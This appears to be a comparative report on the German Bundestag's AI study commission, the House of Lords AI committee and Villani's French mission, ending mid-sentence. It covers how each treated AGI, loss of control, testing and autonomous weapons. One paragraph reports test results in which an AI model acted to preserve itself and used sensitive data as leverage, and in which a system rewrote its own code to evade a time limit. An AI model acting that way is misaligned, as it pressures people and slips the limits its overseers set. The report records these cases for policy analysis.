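# The Bundestag's study commission on artificial intelligence compared with the House of Lords committee, the Villani report and the European Parliament's AIDA committee

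## The German Bundestag's study commission, 2018 to 2020

Between 2017 and 2022, four official inquiries in Europe examined what governments should do about artificial intelligence (AI). A select committee of the House of Lords, the upper house of the British parliament, did so in 2017 and 2018. In the same period, Cédric Villani, a mathematician and member of the French parliament, led a mission for the French prime minister. The Bundestag, Germany's federal parliament, had a study commission from 2018 to 2020, and the European Parliament had a special committee, AIDA, from 2020 to 2022.

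AI research was about sixty years old by then, but the German commission attributed the technology's new importance to five recent developments. Schröder and Röspel (2020), two of its members, reprinted the list in a selection from its report: digitisation had supplied masses of data, computing power had grown exponentially, networks carried data around the world almost without delay, sensors and other hardware had improved, and AI algorithms had become ready for the market. Governments also feared falling behind. In a draft motion of November 2018, the German Green party, Bündnis 90/Die Grünen (2018), warned that Germany was in danger of losing touch with other countries in a key technology. The Greens wanted a European path instead of a blind race with the United States or China, and noted that the European Parliament had passed a resolution on AI in early 2017 and the European Commission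 had presented a plan in April 2018.

Narrow or weak AI does specific tasks, such as recognising speech or playing chess, and lacks the general abilities of a person. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), or strong AI, would have the full range of human intellectual abilities, and a superintelligence would be far more capable than people at nearly all intellectual tasks. According to Plattform Lernende Systeme (2025), a German network of AI experts, the distinction between weak and strong AI dates from the 1980s, and people use "AGI" for very different things, from a technical specification to a vision of the future. A Bundestag committee paper from the electoral term that ended in 2017, before the study commission began, already distinguished the "weak" systems of the day from strong AI and superintelligence.

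The word "safety" can refer to product safety or to preventing loss of control, and the two are easily confused. Product safety means that a system is reliable, robust and tested for the use a company sells it for. For example, a driver-assistance system should recognise a cyclist in the rain. Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system that acts against their intentions. Even strict tests for one use are a poor guide to loss of control, because the concern is what a capable system does in situations its makers did not foresee.

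Four questions bring out how an inquiry dealt with safety in both senses:

- Did its members consider AGI, or set it aside?
- What did they conclude about loss of control?
- What testing or certification did they ask for?
- What did they recommend on misuse and on autonomous weapons?

### Parliamentarians and experts on equal terms

An Enquete-Kommission, or study commission, is a temporary body of Bundestag members and outside experts that prepares decisions on a large subject. Section 56 of the Bundestag's rules of procedure allows the Bundestag to set up such commissions and requires it to do so if a quarter of its members demand it. The AI commission advised parliament, while two other bodies then working on AI, the Digital Council at the chancellery and the Data Ethics Commission, advised the government. Speakers explained this difference in a 2019 talk printed in the journal of FIfF,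 an association of computer scientists for peace and social responsibility.

The motion for a commission on AI is dated 26 June 2018, and the Bundestag voted for it two days later. According to the English executive summary of the final report (Bundestag, 2020), the commission was to examine AI and its effects on society, the economy and the environment, and to develop recommendations for lawmakers based on a common understanding of the technology. The commission began work in September 2018, according to Andreas Steier, a Christian Democratic member.

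The commission's 38 members were 19 members of the Bundestag and 19 experts named by the parliamentary groups. Daniela Kolbe, a Social Democrat, chaired it. Industry was strongly represented. The Bundestag's *Besetzung der Projektgruppen der Enquete-Kommission Künstliche Intelligenz*, which shows who worked on what, lists Andrea Martin of IBM under the liberal FDP. Sebastian Wieczorek of the software company SAP, Wolfgang Ecker of the chip maker Infineon and Susanne Dehmel of Bitkom, the digital industry's association, later signed dissents with the Christian Democrats (CDU/CSU). The researchers included Antonio Krüger, head of the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, and the computer scientists Hannah Bast, chosen by the Greens, and Katharina Zweig, chosen by the Left. Lothar Schröder, who was on the board of the service-sector union ver.di until September 2019, represented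 organised labour.

The members divided the work among six project groups: business; government; health; work, education and research; mobility; and media. The commission and its groups met 94 times in total. A general part of the report covered topics common to all fields, such as data, law, ethics and risk. This structure probably affected how the commission treated safety, because a group on health or mobility naturally considers what can go wrong in a hospital or a car, and no group was responsible for dangers that don't belong to a single field.

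Outsiders could follow some of this. The Bundestag put the experts' presentations online, and the commission published short versions of the groups' results. Three appeared on 19 December 2019, according to the SPD-Bundestagsfraktion's *Der Mehrwert von KI muss sozial sein* (2019), and three more on 25 September 2020, according to the SPD-Bundestagsfraktion's *Arbeit mit KI und trotz KI* (2020). An online platform for comments opened in spring 2020. The nexus Institut, which designed the consultation with the association Liquid Democracy, had also planned focus groups to reach people who would not take part online, but the pandemic prevented these, as well as a trip to Russia and Finland. On 28 September 2020 the commission presented its findings in a livestream with questions from the public. In the programme, the Bundestag's *Mit Künstlicher Intelligenz jetzt Zukunft gemeinsam gestalten!*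 (2020), the six parliamentary groups had half an hour in total for their conclusions. The report came out a month later, so the public's questions are unlikely to have changed it much.

### What the commission recommended

The final report was published on 28 October 2020 as Drucksache (printed paper) 19/23700. It is about 800 pages long and includes 71 dissenting opinions (*Sondervoten*) and 6 replies to them. René Röspel, who led the Social Democrats' members, wrote in the SPD-Bundestagsfraktion's *Künstliche Intelligenz ist die nächste Stufe der Digitalisierung* (2020) that the members had debated, analysed and sometimes quarrelled. The selection he made with Schröder for a trade-union readership reproduces passages unchanged, with page numbers. They chose passages relevant to working life and useful to unions, and listed Schröder's personal preferences among their criteria. The selection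 is therefore reliable for the wording of individual passages, but much less so for the balance of the whole report.

The commission's guiding idea was "human-centred AI", meaning that AI should serve human well-being and dignity and preserve, perhaps strengthen, people's control over how they live and act. The Bundestag's summary also makes an economic argument for this: people will accept AI that they trust, acceptance brings commercial success, and success keeps Europe from depending on systems built around other values. Because the members thought Germany had little chance of shaping AI alone, they asked for a European strategy covering cloud computing, research, data policy and regulation.

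The commission wanted more data sharing, through common standards and trustworthy intermediaries, and support for GAIA-X, a European project for a networked data infrastructure. It wanted the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's privacy law, to keep its balance between privacy and innovation, with clarifications where its application to AI remained uncertain. It judged German research strong in many areas of AI but behind in cutting-edge work, held back by pay and research conditions, and asked for far more funding. On business use, it cited an economics ministry study in which only 5 per cent of firms said they used AI themselves and 75 per cent said it was irrelevant to them.

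The commission paid unusually close attention to work. It asked for an update of co-determination, the legal right of German employees to take part in company decisions through works councils. It reasoned that a learning system keeps changing after its introduction, so a works council's single approval at the start is not enough. It also wanted people, not software, to keep making personnel decisions. Schröder compared the outcome with 21 demands that ver.di had made on AI and found full agreement on 15, partial agreement on four and none on two (state-supported part-time training and the protection of whistleblowers). He had helped to write the text he was assessing, and some of his ratings of full agreement are generous.

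The commission wanted existing authorities to supervise AI because those that already oversee medicine, transport or finance know their field. It said lawmakers should therefore add AI-specific requirements to existing rules where a use creates additional risks. The members considered liability law fundamentally able to secure compensation for damage caused by AI systems. They saw no urgent need for new provisions, but wanted standards to make a system's workings traceable enough for an injured person to prove a claim.

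### The dispute over risk classes

The preference for regulating by sector conflicted with a 2019 recommendation from the government's Data Ethics Commission. The Data Ethics Commission had proposed sorting AI systems in advance into risk classes, regardless of sector, with duties that increase from class to class up to a ban. Under such a scheme, developers know early which duties apply, and a system that falls between two sectors is still supervised. However, the same technique can be harmless in one use and dangerous in another, so a general label may burden the harmless use.

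The Bundestag's summary records that this proposal "was controversial in the Study Commission", but does not name the members on either side. The recommendations show how the members dealt with the disagreement. In the general part, on page 64 of the report, they warned against placing AI systems under blanket suspicion and wanted requirements only for high-risk applications, justified in each case by how critical the system is. The project group on government went further for its own field. On pages 190 and 191, it asked for a risk classification of every state system based on a model learned from data, with the class determining how transparent the system has to be.

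Under the resulting compromise, the state would always classify systems, while companies would face no general classification scheme. The reasoning has a gap, because limiting duties to high-risk applications requires deciding which applications are high-risk, and that already sorts systems into at least two classes. The dispute can only have been about how many classes there should be, who assigns them and whether that happens before a system is in use.

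Members' positions are clearer on related questions than on risk classes. Eight CDU/CSU members of parliament and six experts, among them Wieczorek, Dehmel, Ecker and Krüger, signed a dissent against the summary's chapter on data and the report's recommendations on law. The same eight and four of the six experts dissented from the chapter on people and society, which includes a proposal for a digital tax on platforms' AI-based services. The Left's Petra Sitte and Jessica Tatti, with the sociologist Florian Butollo, dissented from the chapter on business and work. The largest group in parliament, which also led the government, was therefore in the minority on data and platforms, which put recommendations on these subjects at a disadvantage from the start. The evidence on risk classes is later and indirect. According to a parliamentary question that builds on several inquiries by the Left,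 the federal government had over 200 AI applications in use without applying the commission's advice on risk classes. This suggests that the Left favoured classification, at least for the state.

### AGI, control, testing and weapons

The commission set AGI aside in a few sentences. On page 50, as reproduced by Schröder and Röspel, the members wrote that no existing AI system came anywhere near human abilities, that scientists disagreed about how close such systems could ever come, and that such a development was very unlikely in the short or medium term. They therefore concentrated on weak AI that was already in use or realistic within the next few years. In the ethics chapter they put an exclamation mark after "weak" and cautioned readers not to expect a machine that "learns" or "judges" to do so as a human does. Their expectations were modest elsewhere too. The business group's possible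 "moonshot" projects for 2030 included smooth simultaneous translation.

The forecast has held up poorly. As of late 2026, a single model can translate, write software, answer medical questions and operate a computer for a user. Whether such a model counts as AGI depends on the definition, and Plattform Lernende Systeme is right that there are many. But it no longer fits the commission's underlying view of AI as systems for specific tasks.

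The members had excluded strong AI, so they had little reason to discuss loss of control, and the executive summary has no passage on systems that resist correction. They did discuss human responsibility. They wrote on page 79 that only a person can bear it, and on page 198 they asked how often officials actually contradict an AI recommendation. This is also a control problem, because officials may formally make the decisions but in practice follow the software. Schröder gave a green mark to ver.di's demand that AI must be transparent and demonstrably controllable at all times. That demand is difficult to meet because, as the commission wrote on page 49, the behaviour of AI systems is often hard for people to follow.

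The stronger version of the worry reached parliament later, in a Bundestag paper from the electoral term that began in 2025. The paper cites tests in which an AI model acted to protect itself in 84 per cent of scenarios and used sensitive data as leverage. It also cites "AI Scientist", a system made by the Japanese company Sakana AI, which changed its own source code during an experiment to get around a time limit. These were experiments, and the paper draws at least partly on a news site, but they illustrate what the 2020 definition of the subject left out.

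The commission said much more about product safety. It asked the government to press for a uniform European strategy on risk that would include certification, approval procedures and voluntary commitments by companies. It also wanted standards for AI in industrial processes, and "sandboxes" in which developers can test systems under real conditions. Physical safety was to have the highest priority where people and robots share a workplace. The business group considered a label for AI products, modelled on the energy labels on household appliances. The commission proposed stricter rules for the state, with regular checks for discrimination, and disclosure of data sources and quality criteria for high-risk systems. On pages 76 and 77, it ruled out learning systems for discretionary decisions, because German courts must be able to review how an official used discretion and these systems could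 not yet show the considerations behind a result.

The commission treated misuse mainly as a problem of information and privacy. It called for legal limits on the personal data that parties and platforms may use for microtargeting, or tailoring political advertising to individual voters. It opposed the uncontrolled use of upload filters where a judgement depends on context, and suggested examining whether to make the deliberate de-anonymisation of data a crime. The media group looked at deep fakes and social bots. The executive summary does not mention the use of AI to help make biological or chemical weapons.

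Lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision, are the only military subject among the summary's selected recommendations. According to the summary, the federal government "must advocate and work towards a worldwide ban" through a process that as many states as possible can join. However, according to page 194, the project group on government agreed that these weapons should be internationally outlawed (*geächtet*), but its members disagreed on whether negotiations should aim at a prohibition (*Verbot*). The lack of a generally accepted definition also made the discussion harder.

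### Reception and aftermath

Some members of parliament wanted the government to act on the commission's recommendations before the final report. In a written question, they asked what it was doing about them so far and argued that it should act on them at once, before others established practices that might run against the common good and would be hard to undo. The Federal Ministry of Education and Research answered for the government on 9 April 2020. The Bundestag (2020) published the question and answer five days later, half a year before the commission finished.

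The digital industry association Bitkom (2020) praised the report as a mammoth work and a work of reference with lasting value, though one of the association's own executives sat on the commission. Hoffmann (2020), in *Nicht besonders clever*, an article in the weekly *Jungle World*, found no convincing answers in the report on what AI means for journalism. *Künstliche Intelligenz parlamentarisch (mit)gestalten* (Vater and Geitz, 2021), a study of forty years of Enquete reports on information technology, found that recent reports give members of parliament fewer concrete recommendations than earlier ones did. Parts of the AI report support this finding. On social security for platform workers, for instance, the commission recommended setting up another expert commission in the next electoral term. Its proposals for legal limits on microtargeting and rules for state systems are more definite.

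By 2026 the debate in the Bundestag had moved to the AI Act, the European Union law that sets duties according to risk and has been in force since 1 August 2024. A German bill to implement it, the *Gesetz zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz*, came before parliament that year. The Greens thought Germany was moving too slowly and proposed a motion to speed things up. On 10 June the digital committee reported on the motion in the Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Digitales und Staatsmodernisierung* (2026).

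In 2020 the study commission had ruled out learning systems for discretionary decisions. The Left returned to the issue in a Bundestag motion of March 2026, because a government-appointed commission on the welfare state had just proposed using AI for such decisions. The Left also feared that the European rules would be weakened before they took full effect. It wanted the government to oppose any loosening of the AI Act through the "omnibus", a package of amendments at European level, and any exceptions for AI in data protection law. In June the committee recommended rejecting the motion. According to the Bundestag paper on the vote, CDU/CSU, SPD and the right-wing AfD voted for rejection, and the Greens and the Left voted against.

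## The House of Lords select committee, 2017 to 2018

On 29 June 2017 the House of Lords appointed the Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence to consider the economic, ethical and social implications of advances in AI. The committee's *Call for evidence* (2017) gave 31 March 2018 as the deadline for the report, so the members had nine months, whereas the German commission took two years. The Lords finished their inquiry ten weeks before the Bundestag voted to begin its own.

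A select committee takes evidence on a subject and reports to its house. Outsiders can serve as witnesses or advisers, but only members of the house decide on the report's text. In the German commission, by contrast, outside experts made up half the members.

### Thirteen peers and their witnesses

Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, chaired the committee. The 12 other members included the sociologist Lord Giddens, the film producer Lord Puttnam, the science writer Viscount Ridley and the Bishop of Oxford. None of them was an AI researcher. Mateja Jamnik, a computer scientist at Cambridge, advised them, and a data science company taught them to program a neural network. Angélica Agredo Montealegre, a doctoral student, researched the history of British government AI policy for them. That history includes the Alvey programme, a £350 million effort in the 1980s that failed to make British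 computer firms more competitive. The members concluded from this history that AI policy needs clear objectives, and asked for yearly progress reports to Parliament.

The House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence received 223 written submissions and heard 57 witnesses in 22 sessions between October and December 2017, according to its final report, *AI in the UK* (2018). Members visited the AI company DeepMind in London. In Cambridge they visited Microsoft's research laboratory, two start-ups and the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, where researchers from many disciplines study the opportunities and risks of AI over the coming decades.

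The report came out on 16 April 2018. Clement-Jones later told the Lords that the members had reached a "high degree of unanimity", according to Parallel Parliament (2018), a website that republishes parliamentary debates. The report has nothing comparable to the 71 dissenting opinions in the German one, which makes it easier to read but hides any disagreements.

### No AI law for the time being

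The committee thought that general legislation on AI would be inappropriate at that stage. It wanted existing regulators to deal with AI in their own sectors, and a new Government Office for AI to look for gaps. Some witnesses had called for immediate regulation, but few could say which rules they wanted. Others gave practical reasons against a general law. Jerry Fishenden of the University of Surrey, for example, warned that companies might stop calling their software "AI" to escape it. The German commission reached a similar view two years later.

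The members were much stricter about opaque systems. They considered it unacceptable to deploy any AI system with a substantial impact on a person's life unless it could give a full and satisfactory explanation of its decisions. They accepted that this might mean delaying the use of deep neural networks. They wanted regulators to have the power to insist on more transparent systems in safety-critical fields, even if those systems were less accurate. This is hard to reconcile with leaving the law alone, because a regulator needs legal powers to hold back an opaque system. The standard was also very high, and Clement-Jones himself said in 2026 that developers still could not interpret the systems they were building.

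The committee asked the government and the competition authority to review how large technology companies used data and whether they were monopolising it. It also wanted a growth fund for smaller AI companies, more visas for skilled workers and a large investment in retraining.

The members called vague talk of Britain "leading" in AI unrealistic, given how much the United States and China were spending. They thought the country could lead on ethics instead, so they recommended a global summit in London by the end of 2019, where governments, industry, academia and civil society would develop a common framework for the ethical development and use of AI.

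### The five principles

At home, the committee proposed a voluntary AI code for companies and public bodies. UK Parliament's *UK can lead the way on ethical AI, says Lords Committee* (2018) lists the five principles it suggested as a basis:

1. People should develop AI for the common good and the benefit of humanity.
2. AI should be intelligible and fair in its operation.
3. Nobody should use AI to weaken people's privacy or their rights over their data, whether they are individuals, families or whole communities.
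4. Every citizen should be entitled to an education that helps them to thrive alongside AI in their mental, emotional and economic lives.
5. Nobody should ever give AI the "autonomous power to hurt, destroy or deceive human beings".

A body such as the planned Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation could monitor the organisations that signed up to the code and, in extreme cases, withdraw its seal of approval. The committee had reason to doubt that companies would regulate themselves. Timothy Lanfear of the chip maker Nvidia struggled to answer when members asked how the company made sure its staff followed its ethical principles. Mike Lynch, a technology entrepreneur, argued that voluntary measures could not work while people disagreed about what was acceptable. The committee left open the possibility of making the code law later.

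The fifth principle is the most absolute, and the committee did not explain how anyone would apply it. Taken literally, "hurt" and "destroy" rule out all lethal autonomous weapons, yet the committee took no position on an international ban. The principle's scope also depends on what "autonomous" means. The roboticist Noel Sharkey described to the committee a range of weapons, from missiles that pursue a target chosen in advance, through systems like the American Patriot that give an operator a brief chance to veto an automated decision, to fully autonomous weapons that find their own targets. The principle clearly covers the fully autonomous ones, but the committee did not settle the harder question of whether a brief veto counts as enough human control.

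The word "deceive" in the fifth principle also affects ordinary products. The committee's report opens with an imagined day in which a customer phones the bank, talks to "Sarah" and realises that Sarah is software. The customer is a little unnerved but doesn't much mind. Under the principle, the bank would probably have to tell callers at the start that they were talking to software. Developers would need to test whether a system misleads its users, and someone outside the company would have to check the results.

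Even then, the principle would cover only power that people deliberately hand to a machine. If a system learned during training to deceive, without anyone intending it, its makers could say they had never given it that power.

### AGI and what the members heard about it

The committee considered AGI briefly and set it aside. In paragraph 16 the members said that "artificial intelligence" meant narrow AI unless they specified otherwise. They expected narrow systems to have the greatest impact on people's lives, and wrote that there had been "little to no progress" towards AGI. Their only source for this was written evidence from Michael Wooldridge, an Oxford computer scientist.

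Many of Wooldridge's colleagues would probably have agreed with him in 2017, but his statement was thin support for a decision that shaped the whole report. The committee also had evidence that pointed the other way. Eight members had visited DeepMind and heard about its aim to build the first general-purpose learning machine, one that could adapt to any task. According to the note of the visit, no one could fully comprehend what systems might become possible. The committee printed the note as an appendix but did not weigh it against Wooldridge's view. His statement was about the past, so later progress doesn't refute it. But the general-purpose models of late 2026 undermine the expectation that narrow systems would matter most, just as they undermine the German commission's forecast.

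In the summary, the members called the real opportunities and risks of AI "far more mundane" than superintelligence, though still pressing. They also reported complaints that media coverage drew attention to remote threats and away from immediate ones, citing submissions from John Naughton and Toby Walsh.

Other submissions were divided over the risk of human extinction. Wallace (2017), writing for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, told the committee in *Response to the Call for Evidence by the House of Lords* that there was little to no evidence for such fears. Researchers who took them seriously did not always emphasise them. Beard (2017), writing for Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, began *Written Evidence to Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence* with the benefits of AI and how widely people would share them. According to The Entrepreneurs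 Network's *Artificial Intelligence?*, a commentary critical of the Lords, the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who directed Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, did not go into the risks when he appeared as a witness, although his institute's written evidence was explicit about long-term safety. In its chapter on risk, the committee cited the institute on a more immediate danger, the automation of fraudulent emails.

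The subject was already known in Westminster. On 19 July 2017, the day the committee issued its call for evidence, Bostrom and others spoke at a meeting on how to make AI safe for humans. The APPG for Future Generations' *Long Term Artificial Intelligence Risks* shows that the all-party parliamentary group on AI, which Clement-Jones co-chaired, helped to hold the meeting.

The note of the Cambridge visit on 16 November 2017 is the best record of what members heard about long-term risk. Researchers warned that AI could help hackers personalise attacks on a large scale and that countries might enter an arms race. The researchers were not optimistic about international restrictions. Sarah Dillon, who studied stories about AI, was more concerned about systems that were incompetent or whose values were not sufficiently aligned with society's. She told members that malevolent machines were not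 the real issue.

The committee included the warnings about hackers and an arms race in its conclusions. It asked for safeguards against misuse, and wanted Britain to steer other countries away from an arms race and towards cooperation. It left out Dillon's point about values, even though that point is close to the core of the worry about loss of control, which is that a capable system may pursue something its makers did not want. The committee reached no conclusion on loss of control itself.

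### Liability, testing, misuse and weapons

The chapter on mitigating risks begins with liability. English law often asks whether a person could reasonably have foreseen the harm, and the law firm Kemp Little argued that this test is hard to apply to AI because it is difficult to understand how a system reached a decision. Chris Reed, a law professor, expected the courts to find someone liable under existing rules, but conceded that cases might be slow and horribly expensive. His colleague Karen Yeung objected that somebody would already have suffered harm by then. The members could not tell who was right and asked the Law Commission, which reviews the law, to examine the question. The German commission was more confident that existing liability law was adequate.

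The committee asked for little testing. It wanted public funding for tools to check whether training data represented the whole population, which tests for unfairness more than safety. The security company NCC Group suggested considering mandatory third-party checks of AI systems, and committee members visiting DeepMind discussed a quality mark for AI products, but neither idea became a recommendation. The German commission went further on product safety by asking for certification and approval procedures.

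The Cambridge researchers had suggested that about 1 per cent of research on applications with a high risk of misuse should remain unpublished. Two security experts who gave evidence to the committee preferred guidelines to firm rules. The committee took a middle course and recommended that anyone applying for research funding should have to explain how others might misuse the work and what steps would prevent it. This was one of its more practical ideas, because funders could enforce it by withholding money. But it would not have bound companies that finance their own research, and the committee itself had observed that the private sector had taken the lead in AI research.

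The committee admitted that it had not examined autonomous weapons in depth, which Lord Browne of Ladyton later attributed to a lack of capacity (Parallel Parliament, *AI in the UK (Liaison Committee Report) Debate*, 2022). The members concentrated on how such weapons were defined. The Ministry of Defence defined an autonomous system as one "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction". Most of the other governments' definitions that the committee collected required only that a weapon could select and attack targets without human intervention.

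The ministry said that Britain had no fully autonomous weapons and did not intend to develop them, but under its definition hardly any weapon could qualify. A drone that searches an area and picks its own target might count as "automated" instead. The committee warned of "stumbling through a semantic haze into dangerous territory" and gave the government eight months to bring the definition into line with other countries'. The German commission went further and called for a worldwide ban on autonomous weapons.

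### From the government's response to Bletchley Park

When the government responded in June 2018, the Ministry of Defence had no plans to change its definition, so the committee's most precise demand on weapons failed. In December 2020, the Liaison Committee, which oversees the Lords' committees, reviewed progress in *No Room for Complacency* (Parallel Parliament, 2022). It still preferred regulation by sector to general rules for AI, and warned that the ministry's unusual definition would hamper the government's new centre for autonomous military systems.

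The Lords later held the full inquiry into weapons that the 2018 committee had thought necessary, and published its report as *Proceed with Caution*. The government had promised to be "ambitious, safe, responsible" with AI in defence, but the inquiry's members found that the reality fell short of this, according to UK Parliament's *Aspiration vs reality*.

No London summit took place by the end of 2019. The government hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, but it focused on the most capable models, while the 2018 committee had wanted an ethical framework for AI in general. The summit also covered loss of control, which the committee had passed over. The arrival of ChatGPT a year earlier explains the summit better than the committee's 2018 recommendation does.

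Around the time of the summit, the government founded the AI Safety Institute to test advanced models, and in 2025 it renamed it the AI Security Institute. By January 2026 the institute had tested more than 30 models. One of its priorities was to track abilities that could help AI evade human control.

In the meantime, the Lords' Communications and Digital Committee had examined large language models, the systems behind chatbots. It took evidence from July to September 2023, according to techUK's *House of Lords inquiry report on LLMs released*, and reported in February 2024. Parallel Parliament's *Large Language Models and Generative AI (Communications and Digital Committee Report)* (2024) records the later debate. The committee thought a catastrophe with thousands of deaths was unlikely within three years but could not rule it out. It considered a threat to human existence highly unlikely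 within a decade and called apocalyptic fears exaggerated. Its views were close to those of the 2018 committee, but it also wanted the new institute to work out how a catastrophe might happen and what the warning signs would be, which the 2018 committee had not asked anyone to do.

### The superintelligence debates of 2026

By the end of 2025, ministers no longer treated superintelligence as a distraction. In a written answer on 17 December, Baroness Lloyd of Effra, a technology minister, said that much was uncertain but that the possibility of AGI and superintelligence "must be taken seriously", according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

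The Lords then debated the subject several times in four weeks. On 8 January 2026 the Conservative Lord Fairfax of Cameron asked how the government would keep advanced AI safe and controllable. He quoted the head of MI5, the domestic security service, on future systems that "may evade human oversight and control" (Parallel Parliament, 2026). Viscount Camrose, also a Conservative, asked for a shared definition of AGI (Parallel Parliament, *AI Systems*, 2026). He recalled that AGI was more of a thought experiment when he first studied AI in 1999.

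On 26 January Lord Hunt of Kings Heath, a Labour peer, asked about plans to regulate superintelligent AI. According to Parallel Parliament, Lloyd replied that people still disagreed about what superintelligence was and whether anyone could achieve it. She said existing regulators would oversee most AI at the point of use, drawing on the institute's findings. Clement-Jones pointed out that Labour had promised binding rules for the companies developing the most powerful models but, 18 months after taking office, had not even published a consultation.

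Baroness Harding of Winscombe proposed a commission like Mary Warnock's in the 1980s, which settled ethical rules for research on human embryos before much of the science was possible. She had made the same comparison in her written evidence in 2017. Lloyd described the institute's work in reply but did not take up the idea. Three days later, Clement-Jones said his committee had recommended this approach, but the 2018 report presents it more as an example than as a recommendation.

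Hunt returned on 29 January to call for an international moratorium on superintelligence. He argued that countries had agreed on nuclear and chemical weapons in equally turbulent times. According to Parallel Parliament (2026), several peers shared his fears but did not support a moratorium. Baroness Neville-Jones saw no chance of an agreement while Donald Trump was president. Lord Tarassenko thought a moratorium unenforceable. Lord Markham worried that North Korea or terrorists would carry on in secret. Markham's objection is strongest against a unilateral moratorium, which Hunt had not proposed. It also assumes that superintelligence would be easy to build unnoticed, which is doubtful as long as the leading models need enormous data centres.

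Clement-Jones moved furthest from the committee's 2018 position. He said that no method existed to control AI smarter than people, and that a regulator could not manage such a system "just sector by sector". The committee had recommended regulation by sector, but the two views are compatible because it had been writing about narrow AI. The government was now applying the same approach to far more general systems.

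Testing was another weak point. On 22 January a minister told the Lords that the institute did all the necessary tests before any products were rolled out, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*. That assurance was too strong if the tests are voluntary, and a week later Tarassenko noted that they relied on voluntary agreements with the companies. He wanted the government to consult on legally requiring the companies to open their models to the institute.

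Lloyd answered the debate of 29 January without endorsing a moratorium. She mentioned £15 million for research on aligning AI with human intentions and a ten-member network, including the United States and the EU, that works on testing methods. She would not speculate about legislation. Hersey (2026), in *UK govt counters AI superintelligence moratorium call with strategic safety push*, took her main argument to be that Britain would be safest as a leader in developing and deploying AI. A former defence secretary who was retiring from the Lords took the opposite view in a commentary for RUSI, a defence think tank, arguing that Britain's independence in AI depended on prohibiting superintelligence.

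On 3 February a member of the Lords asked for a commission or working group of experts on progress towards superintelligence. The member cited the second International AI Safety Report, published that day, which found that general-purpose AI was improving faster than expected. Lord Leong, replying for the government, said it was taking a proactive, evidence-led approach through the institute and would legislate "where necessary", but carefully and without stifling innovation (Parallel Parliament, *AI Superintelligence Debate*, 2026).

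## Cédric Villani's mission for the French government, 2017 to 2018

Prime Minister Édouard Philippe assigned the French inquiry to one member of parliament, Cédric Villani, rather than to a committee or commission. Villani had from 8 September 2017 to 8 March 2018 to propose an AI strategy for France and Europe. He had won the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, in 2010. He had entered the National Assembly in 2017 for President Emmanuel Macron's party, so the government was taking advice from a member of its own majority.

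Germany's Free Democrats cited the mission as a model in a 2018 motion. The Bundestag's commission, which had equal numbers of politicians and experts, worked very differently.

### One author and a team of six

Villani had no fellow members to persuade and worked with a team of six: Marc Schoenauer, a computer scientist at the national research institute Inria; four staff of the French Digital Council, which advised the government on digital policy; and Bertrand Rondepierre, an engineer from the defence procurement agency. In *For a Meaningful Artificial Intelligence*, Villani (2018) thanked hundreds of experts and thousands of members of the public for their contributions. Many of the public contributors had used an online platform run by the association Parlement & Citoyens. The team travelled to Palo Alto, Beijing, Berlin, London, Tel Aviv and other cities. Two science fiction authors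 supplied short stories.

The report appeared under Villani's name and has no votes or dissenting opinions. A contributor who disagreed with him relied on the team to mention the disagreement. This probably helps explain why the report's position is clearer than the German report's, and it makes the strength of any opposition hard to judge.

### Data against the American and Chinese platforms

Villani feared that France and Europe would become "digital colonies" of American and Chinese companies. Modern AI systems learn from examples, so companies with a lot of data have an advantage. In France, American platforms received almost 80 per cent of visits to the 25 most popular websites in a month. Villani thought the big platforms had already won on personal data, but that Europe could still compete on data from particular sectors, such as health and transport.

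Villani therefore wanted companies and citizens to share more data. The state would act as a trusted third party for companies that pooled their data, and could force them to open some of it in the public interest. The new European right to data portability lets citizens move their data from one service to another, and they could also use it to donate data to public projects. Patients, for example, might give theirs to an institute working on the early detection of a disease.

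Google can use open data too, and an earlier government study had warned that a general duty to share data might mainly benefit the largest internet companies. Villani accepted this warning and recommended deciding case by case whether to require sharing. That limits the problem but does not remove it, because a company with more computing power and engineers will usually get more out of the same data.

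Villani wanted the state to concentrate on four sectors: health, the environment, transport, and defence and security. He left out banking and insurance because companies there were already investing and did not want the state involved. Each sector would have a shared platform with data, software and computing power, as well as sandboxes for real-world tests, in which the authorities would temporarily lift some rules. Public bodies, which spent roughly €70 billion a year on purchases, would buy more innovative products. European law would let them favour European suppliers when competition was unbalanced.

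All these proposals are industrial policy, and they are in the longest part of the report. Villani wrote that the length of this part did not reflect its importance and that the proposals on data were there to support the rest. In response to the usual objection that governments are bad at picking technologies, he proposed setting goals, such as zero-emission transport in cities, and letting companies and researchers compete to reach them. This is a reasonable answer about technologies, but the state would still pick the sectors.

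### Work, ecology and inclusion

Forecasts of job losses differed widely. A well-known Oxford study had estimated that 47 per cent of American jobs were at risk, while a French government advisory council expected about 10 per cent of French jobs to disappear and half to change considerably. Villani did not choose between these forecasts, but proposed a permanent public body that would forecast changes in work and run experiments, such as retraining people in threatened occupations before they lost their jobs. He wanted new rules for employees who only follow a machine's instructions. He was sceptical of a tax on robots because it would discourage the use of AI and because it was hard to define what to tax.

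The chapter on ecology was unusual for its time. Villani wanted a public platform where people could compare the environmental impact of digital products, support for more efficient chips, and the release of public environmental data by 2019. He also repeated an industry forecast that by 2040 computing would need more energy than the world produced. The forecast extrapolated from trends at the time, and he was much less skeptical of it than of warnings about AI itself.

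His main inclusion target was for women to make up 40 per cent of students on digital courses. The summary gives 2020 as the deadline, but the chapter itself gives 2025. He also wanted people using automated public services to have the right to know whether they were talking to a machine and to ask for human help.

### The €1.5 billion plan and the research institutes

Macron presented his plan at an AI summit at the Collège de France in Paris on 29 March 2018 (Cassard, 2019, *Sommet sur l’intelligence artificielle*). France would invest €1.5 billion by 2022. The following week, European Scientist's *Europe trapped in the artificial intelligence paradox* compared this sum with China's efforts. According to the Michael Dukakis Institute's *AIWS Report*, Macron also promised ethical rules to make AI transparent, explainable and non-discriminatory, and hoped to attract French researchers back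 from Silicon Valley.

The research institutes show most clearly what became of Villani's ideas. He thought French research was excellent but scattered among universities, engineering schools and national research bodies, and that companies like Google and Facebook were hiring its best people. A new researcher with eight years of higher education earned about 1.7 times the minimum wage. Villani therefore proposed four to six "interdisciplinary institutes for artificial intelligence", or 3IA. In outline, they would work like this:

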